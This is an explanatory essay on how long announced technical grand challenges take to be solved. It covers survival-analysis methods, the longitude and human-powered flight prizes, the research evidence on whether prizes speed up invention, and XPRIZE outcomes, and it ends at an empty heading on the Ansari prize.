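# How long announced technical grand challenges take to be solved

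## How the waiting time of a challenge is measured

A technical grand challenge is a hard goal that someone announces publicly before anyone has reached it. Its waiting time is the number of years from that announcement to its solution. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 in 1919 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it eight years later. Some challenges begin without prize money. For example, a mathematician states a conjecture, which is a claim that seems true but has no proof, and other mathematicians try to settle it, sometimes for centuries.

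Peña and Stokes (2019), in *Use of Grand Challenges in the Federal Government*, trace the phrase "grand challenge" to a 1991 US law, which used it for scientific problems that needed very powerful computers. Over the next two decades, private foundations and federal agencies extended it to spaceflight, global health and driverless vehicles. By 2013, the Obama White House's *21st Century Grand Challenges* page defined grand challenges as "ambitious but achievable goals" that could capture the public's imagination. The word "achievable" matters for timing because an official who picks goals that look reachable within a decade should expect shorter waits than a mathematician who lists problems that everyone has so far failed to solve.

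Four kinds of challenge have left records that someone can measure:

- prizes, in which a sponsor offers money for a stated feat
- government contests, such as the driverless-vehicle races of DARPA, the US military's research agency
- open problems in mathematics
- engineering targets with a date, such as President Kennedy's promise of a moon landing within the decade, or the US Department of Energy's SunShot goal of making solar power compete with coal on cost by the end of the 2010s

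Awards like the Nobel Prize fall outside all four because they honour work after the fact, with no announced goal or starting date. Some official grand challenges also do not qualify, because they have no defined endpoint. The same White House page lists a brain-research programme meant to "revolutionize our understanding of the human mind", and it is hard to see what test would show its success.

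### Start, finish and list

Estimates of how long challenges take depend on when timing starts and ends and which challenges are included. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they measure how long patients live after a diagnosis. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) tell readers to state what the event is and when observation begins and ends, and advise choosing an end point that nobody can misclassify.

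The measured waiting time for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends heavily on which dates are used. The theorem holds that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Times Higher Education's *Wiles plus Fermat equals a tidy sum* (1997) dates Pierre de Fermat's statement of it to 1636. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof on 27 June 1908, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, and Andrew Wiles collected the money in 1997. MathWorld's *Wolfskehl Prize* entry dates the proof to 1993–1995. The wait was therefore 87 years counted from the prize announcement to the finished proof, or 361 years counted from Fermat's statement to the payment.

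The choice of dates matters more for short waits, because a year or two is a larger share of the total. Peña and Stokes write that DARPA issued its first driverless-vehicle challenge in 2002. *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a small dataset from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the challenge as starting in 2004, the year of the first race. A Stanford team won in 2005, so the wait was three years by the first date and one year by the second.

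Finish dates are harder to set than start dates, because a solution, its acceptance by judges and the payment can be years apart, and payment may never come. AI Impacts lists the longitude prize as running from 1714 to 1735 and marks it "Awarded" to the clockmaker John Harrison. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, says that the board in charge never gave Harrison the prize money. If payment marked the finish, longitude would count as unsolved, even though sailors went on to use Harrison's method. The better finish date is when someone first met the stated terms, even if the judges recognised the achievement later. Similarly, the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) recommends paying the first team to achieve the goal rather than the first to report it.

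AI Impacts included a prize in its list only if the prize had a well-specified goal, reachable mainly through intellectual or technological progress, and the sponsor had named a sum before anyone succeeded. These rules are sensible, but the researchers spent only 10 to 12 hours on the search and warn that they did not investigate every prize that seemed to qualify. A short search tends to find the prizes that people still talk about, and people talk more about prizes that somebody won. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by how cases got onto the list.

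### Threshold prizes and best-entry contests

A threshold prize pays only when someone reaches a stated level of performance, however long that takes. A best-entry contest pays the best entrant on a date the organiser has fixed. Windham calls the two types "goal-oriented" and "best-entry" contests, and the National Research Council calls them "first-past-the-post" and "best-in-class". Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, credit the economist Curtis Taylor with distinguishing innovation contests, which have a fixed threshold and no deadline, from research tournaments, which have a deadline and judge entries against each other.

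The waiting time reflects a challenge's difficulty only for a threshold prize, which is awarded for reaching a set goal. The wait then depends on how hard the goal is and how much effort people put into it. If an organiser instead announces in January that the best robot in December will win, the wait is eleven months however well the robots perform.

The Loebner Prize, which Hugh Loebner founded in 1990 for computers that converse like people, combined a grand prize for meeting a fixed goal with an annual contest. Loebner pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose answers nobody could tell from a human's. Each year a smaller prize of $2,000 went to the "most human" entrant, which only had to beat that year's rivals. By the time of Windham's survey in 1999, the annual contest had produced a series of winners, but nobody had won the grand prize. A dataset that doesn't separate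 the two prizes could record the Loebner Prize as won within a year or two of its founding.

Sponsors still have good reasons to run best-entry contests. Taylor (1995) points out in *Digging for Golden Carrots* that a sponsor often cannot observe researchers' effort, and that a court cannot verify what their research has produced. This makes an ordinary contract hard to write, and a tournament with a prize fixed in advance avoids the problem.

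Many contests mix the two forms. A threshold prize may carry an expiry date, an arrangement the National Research Council's committee generally prefers. A best-entry contest may set a minimum standard and pay nobody who falls short. In 1992 a group of American utilities offered $30 million to the manufacturer with the best energy-efficient refrigerator, provided it used at least 25 percent less energy than regulations required. From such a contest we can learn only whether anyone had met the minimum by the closing date. We can't tell how much earlier someone might have met it, or how much longer the entrants would have needed if they all failed.

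### Open cases and the survival curve

Most lists of challenges include some that nobody has solved, and for these only a minimum waiting time is known. For example, a conjecture from 1980 that was still open in 2020 has a waiting time of more than 40 years. Statisticians call such an observation "right-censored" because the unknown part of the wait lies to the right on a timeline.

Leaving out the open cases can badly distort an estimate of waiting time. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, the 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier behind the standard way of including them, gives an example with items on a life test. One batch of 100 items is tested for two years, and 15 survive. A second batch of 1,000 is tested for only one year, and 250 survive. If we estimate the share of items that last two years by discarding those 250, because their fate is unknown, we divide 15 by the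 remaining 850 and get under 2 percent. Kaplan and Meier call this "an absurd result", since 15 percent of the first batch lasted two years. Their own method gives about 13 percent.

The method, now known as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, estimates a survival curve, which shows the share of challenges still unsolved a given number of years after announcement. It divides the wait into shorter stretches and multiplies together the chances that a challenge unsolved at the start of each stretch is still unsolved at its end. To stay unsolved for ten years, for example, a challenge must stay unsolved for the first two years, then the next three, and so on. A challenge that is still unsolved when its record ends counts in every stretch up to that point and then leaves the calculation.

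In an invented example of five challenges, three were solved, after 2, 5 and 10 years. The other two were still open when the data ended, one after 8 years and one after 12.

| Years since announcement | What happens | Challenges under observation just before | Share that stays unsolved | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | solution | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | solution | 4 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | record ends, still open | 3 | no change | 0.6 |
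| 10 | solution | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 12 | record ends, still open | 1 | no change | 0.3 |

The curve falls from 0.6 to 0.3 at 10 years, because only two challenges have a record that long and one of them was solved then. The median waiting time is the point at which the curve first reaches one half or less, which here is 10 years. The median of the three solved challenges alone is 5 years, so leaving out the two open ones makes the challenges look twice as quick to solve as the full data suggest.

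The curve stops at 12 years because the data don't cover later years. For those years, Kaplan and Meier's method shows only that the true share lies between zero and the curve's last value, 0.3. The late steps deserve little trust because they rest on very few cases, as the right-hand end of any such curve does.

The estimator assumes that no case leaves observation for a reason connected with how soon it would have been solved. Lists of challenges can easily violate this assumption. If sponsors tend to withdraw the prizes that look hopeless, and a dataset stops following a prize once it is withdrawn, the hard cases drop out early and the curve falls too fast. A dataset can avoid this by tracking the goal after the prize is withdrawn.

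Kaplan and Meier raise a related problem with an example from surgery. If surgeons changed their technique five years ago, the change can have affected only the recent patients, so one curve for all patients mixes two different situations. A list that combines seventeenth-century conjectures with those of the 1990s has the same problem. Recent challenges can inform only the early part of the curve, so the later part comes entirely from old ones, which fewer people worked on, with older tools, for much of the time they were open.

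### Constant rates and half-lives

A survival curve can be summed up in one number if the yearly solution rate is constant. That rate is the chance that a challenge still open at the start of a year gets solved during it; statisticians call it the hazard rate. Write it as r. The formulas are those of the exponential distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components, as in NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook:

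- the share still unsolved after t years is exp(−rt)
- the half-life, by which time half the challenges have solutions, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r
- the mean waiting time is 1/r

(Strictly, r is a continuous rate and the chance of a solution within one year is 1 − exp(−r). For small rates the two nearly coincide: at r = 0.01 the yearly chance is 0.995 percent.)

With r = 0.01 the mean is 100 years and the half-life is only 69. A few very long waits pull the mean up, and about 37 percent of challenges outlast it. Confusing the two measures can easily lead to misreading this literature. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, settle on a rate of 0.01 a year for a list of conjectures from Wikipedia, which gives a mean of 100 years. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fits a half-life of 117 years to another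 list, also from Wikipedia. That half-life means a rate of about 0.006 a year and a mean of 169 years, so conjectures are resolved about 1.7 times as fast in the first estimate as in the second, a larger difference than comparing 100 with 117 suggests.

For the five invented challenges, the best estimate of a constant rate is the number of solutions divided by the total years of observation. That is 3 divided by 37 (2 + 5 + 8 + 10 + 12), or 0.081 a year, which gives a half-life of about 8.5 years. At that rate, about 20 percent of such challenges would still be open after 20 years, a point for which the Kaplan–Meier curve gives no estimate. This rough estimate depends on the rate staying constant. In real lists, which mix easy and hard challenges, the rate should fall with time because the easy ones tend to be solved first.

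### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use base rates because the details of a single hard problem seldom show when someone will solve it. The record of similar problems gives them a starting number, which they can adjust if they know something particular about the case. Bergal offers the conjecture data as a possible prior for open theoretical problems in AI "to the extent" that they resemble mathematical ones, though a survival curve cannot show how close that resemblance is.

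In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland published one such forecast in *New Scientist*, for a period that has now ended. They used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a chance of about 50 percent that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Readers objected that the sample left out every problem still open. Hisano and Sornette instead used 144 conjectures, 84 of them open, and got 41 percent, though they doubted that such sparse data from a field that had grown so much could support a firm conclusion.

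Hisano and Sornette forecast a 41 percent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. It was not, but that is only weak evidence against the forecast. A bigger worry is that the forecast may have counted years that had already passed. Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971, and at a constant rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of a solution within the 53 years to 2024 is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 53), or 41 percent. But by 2012 the problem was known to have gone unsolved for 41 years, and under a constant rate those years do not affect the chance of a later solution. Only the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 should count, which gives a chance of about 11 percent. The match with 41 percent could be a coincidence, since Hisano and Sornette say that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians.

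## Prizes for one fixed goal: longitude and human-powered flight

For the British longitude reward of 1714, the best-known threshold prize with one fixed goal, the wait for a solution was 21, 47 or 59 years, depending on which event counts as the finish. The length is ambiguous even though such prizes ought to be the easiest challenges to time, since the announcement supplies the start date and the rules describe the finish.

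### Longitude

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at a home port can work out how far east or west the ship is. The Sun and stars give the local time, but keeping track of the home time through weeks at sea was difficult. According to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*, Isaac Newton told a parliamentary committee in 1714 that nobody had yet made a watch that could do this, because of the ship's motion and changes in heat and moisture.

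Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree (60 geographical miles), £15,000 for accuracy to 40 miles, and £20,000 for accuracy to 30 miles. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors* reproduces the clause. AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025) puts the top reward at more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages. Thirty miles is half a degree, or two minutes of time. The test was a voyage to the West Indies, which took around six weeks, so a clock could drift by only about three seconds a day to earn the full £20,000.

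John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, brought his first sea clock, H1, to London in 1735. It went to Lisbon and back the next year. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* recounts that on the way home Harrison correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. The commissioners who judged the reward, later called the Board of Longitude, first met in 1737 and agreed to pay him £500 towards a better clock. H2 never had a sea trial, because Harrison found a basic flaw in it. He worked on H3 for 19 years but had trouble getting it to keep time closely enough. H4, which succeeded, resembled a large pocket watch, with a balance that swung faster and wider than an ordinary watch's.

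Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. After correction for the rate of gain or loss Harrison had predicted, the watch was five seconds off. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, that is an error of less than one mile at Jamaica's latitude, where the limit was 30. The commissioners called the test insufficient and ordered another, to Barbados, in 1764. There the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne independently measured the island's longitude by observing the moons of Jupiter, and in February 1765 the commissioners accepted that H4 had kept within the strictest limit.

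The Board still did not pay in full. The 1714 Act set a single voyage as the test but also required a method "Practicable and Useful at Sea", and the commissioners doubted that one good watch met that requirement. *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017) defends them because they did not know how the watch worked, whether other makers could copy it, or whether its success was luck. Parliament therefore split the reward in 1765. Harrison received £10,000 after explaining the mechanism, and the rest was to follow once other makers had produced similar timekeepers. The Harrisons thought this changed the rules after the fact, which it arguably did. John Harrison appealed to George III, and in 1773 Parliament voted him another £8,750, as recorded in the *Annual Register* and in the Yorkshire Almanac's *Parliament belatedly awards John Harrison part of the prize due to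 him*. Windham's statement that the Board never gave Harrison the prize money is too strong, since he got about half of it under the 1765 terms.

| Event taken as the finish | Year | Waiting time from 1714 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 reaches London | 1735 | 21 years |
| H4 sails for Jamaica | 1761 | 47 years |
| H4 passes the Barbados test | 1764 | 50 years |
| Parliament pays the last large sum | 1773 | 59 years |

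AI Impacts dates the solution to 1735 without giving a reason. That date is hard to defend, because H1 had not yet made an ocean voyage and Harrison later asked for money to build something better. If the problem was solved when someone first met the accuracy terms, it took 47 years, or 48 if counted to the ship's arrival in January 1762. If the method also had to be "practicable and useful", the date could be much later. H4 never went into regular production, and the chronometers that sailors eventually bought followed different designs, chiefly by John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw. Royal Museums Greenwich dates their wider use to the start of the 1800s, nearly 90 years after the Act.

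Meanwhile a rival method had also matured. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so its position can be used to tell the time. A navigator measures the angle between the Moon and a star, looks up the Greenwich time at which that angle occurs, and compares it with local time. The method demands great precision, because an error of one sixtieth of a degree in the angle shifts the longitude by nearly half a degree, and half a degree was the limit for the top reward. Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer, produced sufficiently accurate lunar tables in the 1750s. Maskelyne tried them on a voyage to St Helena in 1761 and was 1½ degrees out, while reckoning from the ship's speed and heading could be 10 degrees out, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. He then organised the *Nautical Almanac*, which listed the Moon's positions computed in advance. The first edition covered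 1767.

Navigators combined the two methods, though popular accounts present them as rivals. *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) describes how the crew on James Cook's voyages took a fix from the sea clock every few weeks and used the Moon to reset it. Although the two methods were quite different, they became workable within about six years of each other, after more than four decades in which neither had been good enough. This suggests that general progress in instruments and astronomy did much to determine when the longitude problem was solved, though one pair of events can't establish it.

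The start date is also debatable. Spain, the Dutch Republic and France had all offered longitude prizes before 1714. The wait was 163 years if counted from Philip III of Spain's offer in 1598.

### Human-powered flight

In 1959 Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, offered £5,000 for the first aircraft to fly a figure of eight on human power alone. The pilot had to round two markers half a mile apart and clear ten feet at the start and finish. The figure of eight required a turn in each direction, so a glide or a long hop could not win.

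British teams soon had aircraft flying. A Southampton University aircraft flew in 1961, and in 1962 the Puffin, built by engineers at the aircraft maker de Havilland, covered more than half a mile in a straight line. Both had smooth, enclosed wings and low drag, but they were heavy for their purpose and took a great deal of skilled labour to build, so a crash could set a team back by months. They failed at turning, because in a tight turn the outer end of a very long wing moves much faster than the inner end and produces more lift, which tips the aircraft over. The pilots had little power or height to spare for correcting this.

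Kremer raised the prize to £50,000 in 1973 and opened it to all nationalities. Paul MacCready, a Californian engineer and former gliding champion, noticed that this was about $100,000, the size of a debt he had taken on by guaranteeing someone else's loan. He started from a hang glider instead of a sailplane. For an aircraft of a given shape, the power needed to stay level varies as

P ∝ W^(3/2) / √S

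where W is the total weight and S the wing area. Tripling the span and the depth of the wing multiplies its area by nine, so if the weight stays the same the power falls to a third. A hang glider and its pilot need somewhat more than one horsepower. A third of that is about what a trained cyclist can hold for several minutes.

MacCready saw that he could triple the size without adding weight, because a slow aircraft can get its strength from external wires. Earlier designers had avoided wires because they create drag, but at ten miles an hour the drag is small. His Gossamer Condor had a wingspan of 96 feet, weighed about 70 pounds and was made mostly of thin aluminium tube, piano wire and plastic film. The team could often mend it quickly with tape and spare tube, and so tried out far more designs than its rivals. To turn, the pilot twisted the wing to give the slower inner side more lift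 and tilted a small forward wing to pull the nose round. Bryan Allen, a cyclist and hang-glider pilot, completed the course on 23 August 1977, about a year after MacCready began and 18 years after Kremer's first offer.

Little in the Condor was new in 1977. Its materials had been on sale since the 1950s, so a team with the same idea could plausibly have won within a few years of the first announcement. The prize seems to have taken 18 years to win mainly because it took that long for someone to approach the problem differently, which is hard to forecast from any trend in technology.

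Kremer then offered £100,000 for a crossing of the English Channel, and Allen pedalled MacCready's Gossamer Albatross from England to France on 12 June 1979, in just under three hours. This prize took only two years to win because the winning team already existed and had solved the hardest part. A dataset that treats the two prizes as independent cases would make human-powered flight look easier than it was.

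A human-powered helicopter took much longer. The American Helicopter Society announced the Sikorsky Prize in 1980. To win, a team had to hover for 60 seconds, climb to three metres during the flight and stay within a ten-metre square. Hovering is harder than flying forward because the rotors must supply all the lift by pushing air down. The ideal power again varies as weight to the power 3/2 divided by the square root of area, here the area the rotors sweep. A student team in California hovered for about seven seconds in 1989, and a Japanese team hovered for about 19 in 1994, both well below the required height.

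AeroVelo, a small group that grew out of the University of Toronto, won the prize on 13 June 2013, 33 years after it was announced, with a 64-second flight of a machine called Atlas. Atlas had four rotors, each about 20 metres across. For the combined weight of machine and pilot, around 130 kilograms, the formula gives an ideal power of roughly 800 watts, ignoring losses and the help a rotor gets from being close to the ground. A strong cyclist can exceed that for a few seconds but not for a minute, so the pilot had to climb fast and then descend gently while his power fell. A University of Maryland team had come close the year before but had not met every condition in one flight.

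The Orteig Prize, for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris, is harder to time because it lapsed. Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered it in 1919 for five years, and nobody made a serious attempt. He renewed it in the mid-1920s, when engines had become far more reliable. Several teams then quickly took up the challenge, and six airmen died in preparations or attempts before Charles Lindbergh landed in Paris in May 1927. The goal took eight years to reach, counting from the original offer.

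| Prize | Announced | Won | Waiting time | Last improvement or renewal of the offer | Years from then to the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orteig | 1919 | 1927 | 8 | renewed in the mid-1920s | 2 to 3 |
| Kremer, figure of eight | 1959 | 1977 | 18 | 1973, £50,000 and open to all nationalities | 4 |
| Kremer, Channel | 1977 | 1979 | 2 | none | – |
| Sikorsky | 1980 | 2013 | 33 | 2009, $250,000 | 4 |

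The last column suggests that improving or renewing an offer can bring a win sooner. In three of these cases, the win came within four years of such a change, after long stretches in which little happened. The link to the money is unusually direct in MacCready's case because of his debt. But sponsors tend to improve an offer when the goal has started to look reachable, as Orteig probably did when he renewed his, so some of these wins might have come roughly as soon on the old terms.

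### AI Impacts' list of prizes

The AI Impacts list is one of the few attempts to compare such cases. Five of its eight rows describe single prizes that somebody won, and their dates imply waits of 1, 2, 8, 18 and 21 years, with a median of 8 and a mean of 10. Counting longitude as 47 years instead of 21 leaves the median unchanged and raises the mean to about 15.

Even the corrected figures are weak evidence of difficulty. The waits of one and two years are for the DARPA driverless-vehicle race and a NASA contest for efficient aircraft, and the organisers chose the dates of both. Two other rows combine six XPRIZE competitions and the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics, and the remaining row covers a quarter-century of aviation prizes from the *Daily Mail* newspaper, with the outcome "Other". If each prize is counted separately and the *Daily Mail* prizes are left out, the list has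 18 prizes, of which 11 were still open in August 2022. The median of 8 years excludes those 11.

The list also omits the Sikorsky Prize, the Kremer Channel prize, and any prize that expired or that a sponsor withdrew. Such prizes existed. By 1820 the French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had paid out only about 42 percent of the 184,000 francs in prizes it had offered since its founding in 1801. A French award of 100,000 francs for a cure for cholera remained largely unclaimed well into the twentieth century. Because of these omissions, the list is a useful starting point for a dataset but not a sound basis for estimating a base rate.

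### Whether prizes bring solutions forward

If prizes speed up solutions, the time taken to reach prize goals will understate how long similar goals take without a prize. The longitude prize, the case sponsors cite most often, is weak evidence that they do. Works in Progress's *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) points out that over 23 years, commissioners rejected more than a hundred proposals one by one before any justified a meeting. Mayer, born nine years after the Act, sent his tables to Britain only after his friends kept urging him. A series of small grants sustained Harrison, totalling £4,000 by 1760, when the Astronomer Royal earned £100 a year. The essay concludes that the Board mattered more for funding development than for offering a large prize.

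This is slightly overstated. Harrison came to London partly because of the reward, and without the Act there would have been no Board to make the grants. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers and argue that the prize drew in key inventors, the grants paid for research, and patents encouraged inventors to disclose their findings. An earlier version with the same title, Nicholas (2015), reports that the timing of the grants did not systematically influence entry or patenting.

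The economic historian Zorina Khan makes a broader case against the standard anecdotes about prizes. She argues that a solution that followed a prize need not have come from it, since people had worked on longitude for more than a century before 1714 and several governments had offered large sums without result. She also finds that many of the stories are wrong in detail. Nicolas Leblanc found a way to make soda from salt after the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize, but he never received the prize. John Wesley Hyatt, the supposed winner of a $10,000 prize for a substitute for ivory billiard balls, never collected the money and made his living from patents and companies. The inventor of margarine did receive a French prize for a butter substitute, but other inventors were already pursuing the idea. When sponsors fail to pay someone who has met the terms, later inventors have less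 reason to believe the next offer.

Her statistical evidence is less directly relevant to waiting times. Much of it concerns medals at industrial exhibitions, where judges compared finished products and seem to have favoured wealthy exhibitors. That is a fair criticism of prize juries in general, but it does not apply to the Kremer or Orteig prizes, which were awarded for completing a set course.

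Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, searched for studies that estimate what would have happened without a prize and found only one that tests whether prizes announced in advance lead to more inventions. That study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), uses records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held shows almost every year from 1839 to 1939 and tested ploughs, reapers and steam engines in the field. The Society published its list of prizes a year ahead, so the researchers could test whether a type of machine attracted more entries and more patents in the years when it had prizes on offer.

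The obvious trap is that the Society might have offered prizes where invention was already speeding up. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated the prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, which is unlikely to have matched any natural rhythm of invention. Brunt and colleagues treat these years as the most reliable, and their results depend on them:

- Over the whole century, doubling the prize money went with about 7 percent more entries, and each extra medal with about 12 percent more.
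- Over the whole century, prizes had no statistically detectable effect on patents.
- In the rotation years, an extra medal went with about 8 percent more patents in that category, while doubling the prize money added less than 1 percent.
- Among patents whose owners later paid to renew them, a sign that they were worth something, the figure in the rotation years was 18 percent per medal, though this weakened when the researchers controlled for prize money.

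They also found no sign that prizes made inventors more likely to switch from one kind of machine to another. Inventors who never entered the shows also patented more in the prize categories, perhaps because they learned from the prizes where the demand was.

The finding is credible but modest, and it comes from 17 years and 12 categories of machinery. Brunt and colleagues concede that inventors may have delayed their work to coincide with a show, or patented inventions they would otherwise not have patented. Either would raise the number of patents in a show year without any additional progress. The study also counts patents rather than measuring how long a goal takes to reach. If a prize raised the yearly solution rate by the same 8 to 18 percent, which is a rough guess, a mean wait of 20 years would fall to between 17 and 18.5 years, a difference too small to see in a list of a few dozen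 prizes.

The effect was probably larger in human-powered flight, where the aircraft had no commercial use and the prize was one of the few reasons to build one. Farm machinery already had paying customers, and shipowners had plenty of reason to want a way to find longitude. It is hard to say whether the same holds for large modern prizes. Kudymowa and colleagues report only medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation at all, and they found no rigorous measurement of what such prizes achieve beyond the winning entry.

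## The thirty XPRIZE competitions

The XPRIZE Foundation, an American nonprofit, has run large prize competitions since 1996. Its founder, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, modeled it on the Orteig Prize. To mark its thirtieth year, XPRIZE described its first thirty competitions, giving the goal, prize money and any winner of each. By then, 23 had finished and seven were still running. Twenty of the finished competitions had produced a grand prize winner. The three that had not were Archon Genomics (fast, cheap DNA sequencing), Google Lunar (a private moon landing) and Rapid Reskilling (job training).

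XPRIZE has an interest in looking successful, and its claims about impact are loose. It credits its first prize with launching a commercial space industry worth $469 billion, though commercial satellites are decades older than the prize. Its record of which competitions produced a winner is much easier to check. XPRIZE's list also includes competitions missing from AI Impacts' 2022 dataset, which counts only six XPRIZEs, one awarded and five ongoing. The dataset omits Archon and Google Lunar, which had both ended years earlier without a winner.

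Four of the seven pending competitions have since ended. Limelight Rainforest won the Rainforest prize in November 2024 and Mati Carbon won the Carbon Removal prize in April 2025. Feed the Next Billion, which sought substitutes for chicken and fish, ended in October 2024 without a grand prize winner, and Wildfire also ended without one in September 2026. In total, 27 competitions have finished, 22 with a winner and five without. XPRIZE plans to award the other three in 2027 (Quantum Applications), 2029 (Water Scarcity) and 2030 (Healthspan).

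The list gives few launch dates, but XPRIZE's other pages and press reports include them for seven of the finished competitions, including four of the five that nobody won.

| Competition | Launched | Ended | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 1996 | October 2004 | 8 | won |
| Archon Genomics | October 2006 | 2013 | 7 | cancelled |
| Google Lunar | September 2007 | March 2018 | 10.5 | expired |
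| Rainforest | 2019 | November 2024 | 5 | won |
| Feed the Next Billion | 2020 | October 2024 | 4 | no grand prize winner |
| Carbon Removal | April 2021 | April 2025 | 4 | won |
| Wildfire | April 2023 | September 2026 | 3.4 | no grand prize winner |

The four competitions launched since 2019 all lasted three to five years, whether or not anyone won. We'd expect this if the organiser sets the length.

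### How few of the waits measure difficulty

Twenty-two winners from 27 competitions is a success rate of 81 percent. That figure is misleading, because most of these competitions were almost bound to have a winner. Going by the goals as XPRIZE describes them, they divide roughly as follows:

- Three were threshold prizes: Ansari, Archon and Google Lunar. A team won one of them.
- Eight combined a minimum performance with a date for the finals: Lunar Lander, Progressive Automotive, Oil Cleanup, Tricorder (a portable medical device), Rapid Reskilling, Feed the Next Billion, Carbon Removal and Wildfire. Teams won five.
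- Sixteen were best-entry contests. All sixteen had a winner.

If we leave out the best-entry contests, teams won six of the remaining eleven, or 55 percent. This classification is approximate, since XPRIZE's full rules may contain minimum requirements that its short descriptions omit. Some of the goals are also hardly technical. Rapid Reskilling asked teams to train 5,000 workers and place them in jobs in three industries within ten months, and one of the literacy contests rewarded whoever spread existing apps to the most people.

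For the best-entry contests, the waiting time depends mostly on XPRIZE's schedule. Part of it is the length of the test. The Global Learning competition measured what children learned from tablet software over 15 months. In the Rainforest final, each team had 24 hours to survey a square kilometre of forest and another 48 to report what it had found. XPRIZE gave the prize to Limelight for the "most impactful" findings (XPRIZE, 2024) and had not set a number of species that a team needed to find to win.

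The eight competitions with a minimum are more informative, but they may overstate how long the minimum took to become achievable. Carbon Removal began on Earth Day, 22 April 2021, and XPRIZE announced the winner on 23 April 2025, four years and a day later. The finalists had to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide during the last year. Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland to absorb the gas, was one of four finalists to pass that mark, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Jackson School Alumnus' Company Wins XPRIZE in Carbon Removal*, so the judges had to choose among them. In the Oil Cleanup competition, the winner recovered oil at nearly double the required rate. In both cases the minimum was achievable by the closing date, and possibly long before.

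For Carbon Removal, we know only that the waiting time was at most four years. Statisticians call such a case left-censored, whereas in an open case we know only the minimum waiting time. Kaplan and Meier's original method can't use left-censored cases, but Bruce Turnbull extended it to them in the 1970s. Recording Carbon Removal as "solved after 4 years" is a common-sense shortcut, but it may make the goal look harder than it was.

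The winner is also not always the first team to meet the goal. In the Lunar Lander competition, Armadillo Aerospace flew the required course first, but Masten Space Systems won the grand prize because its craft landed more precisely. A dataset of solution times should use the date of the first successful flight.

### Awards without a solution

The Wildfire competition shows how easily a dataset could record a failure as a success. One track required drones or robots that could find and put out a dangerous fire within ten minutes, anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres, while leaving decoy fires alone. The other was for detecting fires from space. When the competition began, Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023) reported that XPRIZE and the competitors were still working out how to test the systems.

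*How to win an XPRIZE* (Mouallem, 2026) describes the drone finals in Alaska in June 2026. Five of the 29 teams that qualified for the track reached the final. One left to concentrate on paying customers, another dropped out, and a third withdrew hours before its test, after US aviation regulators refused to approve its original capsule for dropping fire suppressant. A fourth, Dryad Networks, had to postpone because equipment arrived late. The fifth, Anduril, a large American defence company, failed to detect either of its first two test fires.

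Nobody won the Wildfire grand prize, but the headline of the official announcement was that XPRIZE (2026) "Awards $4.55M to Innovators". Anduril received $2.2 million of that, and the release calls the recipients "awardees". Anyone compiling a dataset from headlines would probably mark Wildfire as won. XPRIZE's website could mislead in a different way. In early December 2026 it still listed Wildfire among its current challenges, because the competition has moved into a follow-up phase of 12 to 15 months to help put the technology to use. The correct entry is an open case with a minimum wait of about three years, from the launch to the finals.

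Other failed competitions also paid out money. Four finalists in Rapid Reskilling shared $1.5 million in place of a grand prize. Feed the Next Billion had paid its semifinalists $3 million before the judges decided that no product matched chicken or fish on every count. XPRIZE (2024) reported that the teams "came close" and that all matched the protein content of the original. That may be right, but an organiser has an incentive to describe a failed competition this way, and "close" is not an estimate of how many more years the teams needed.

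Failing in a final is weaker evidence that a challenge is difficult than a decade of failed attempts. The Wildfire teams had one week in Alaska, and some of their problems there were with paperwork and shipping. A team may well meet the ten-minute standard within a few years, but the competition will be over by then, so its records will not include the result.

### Ansari: won just before the deadline

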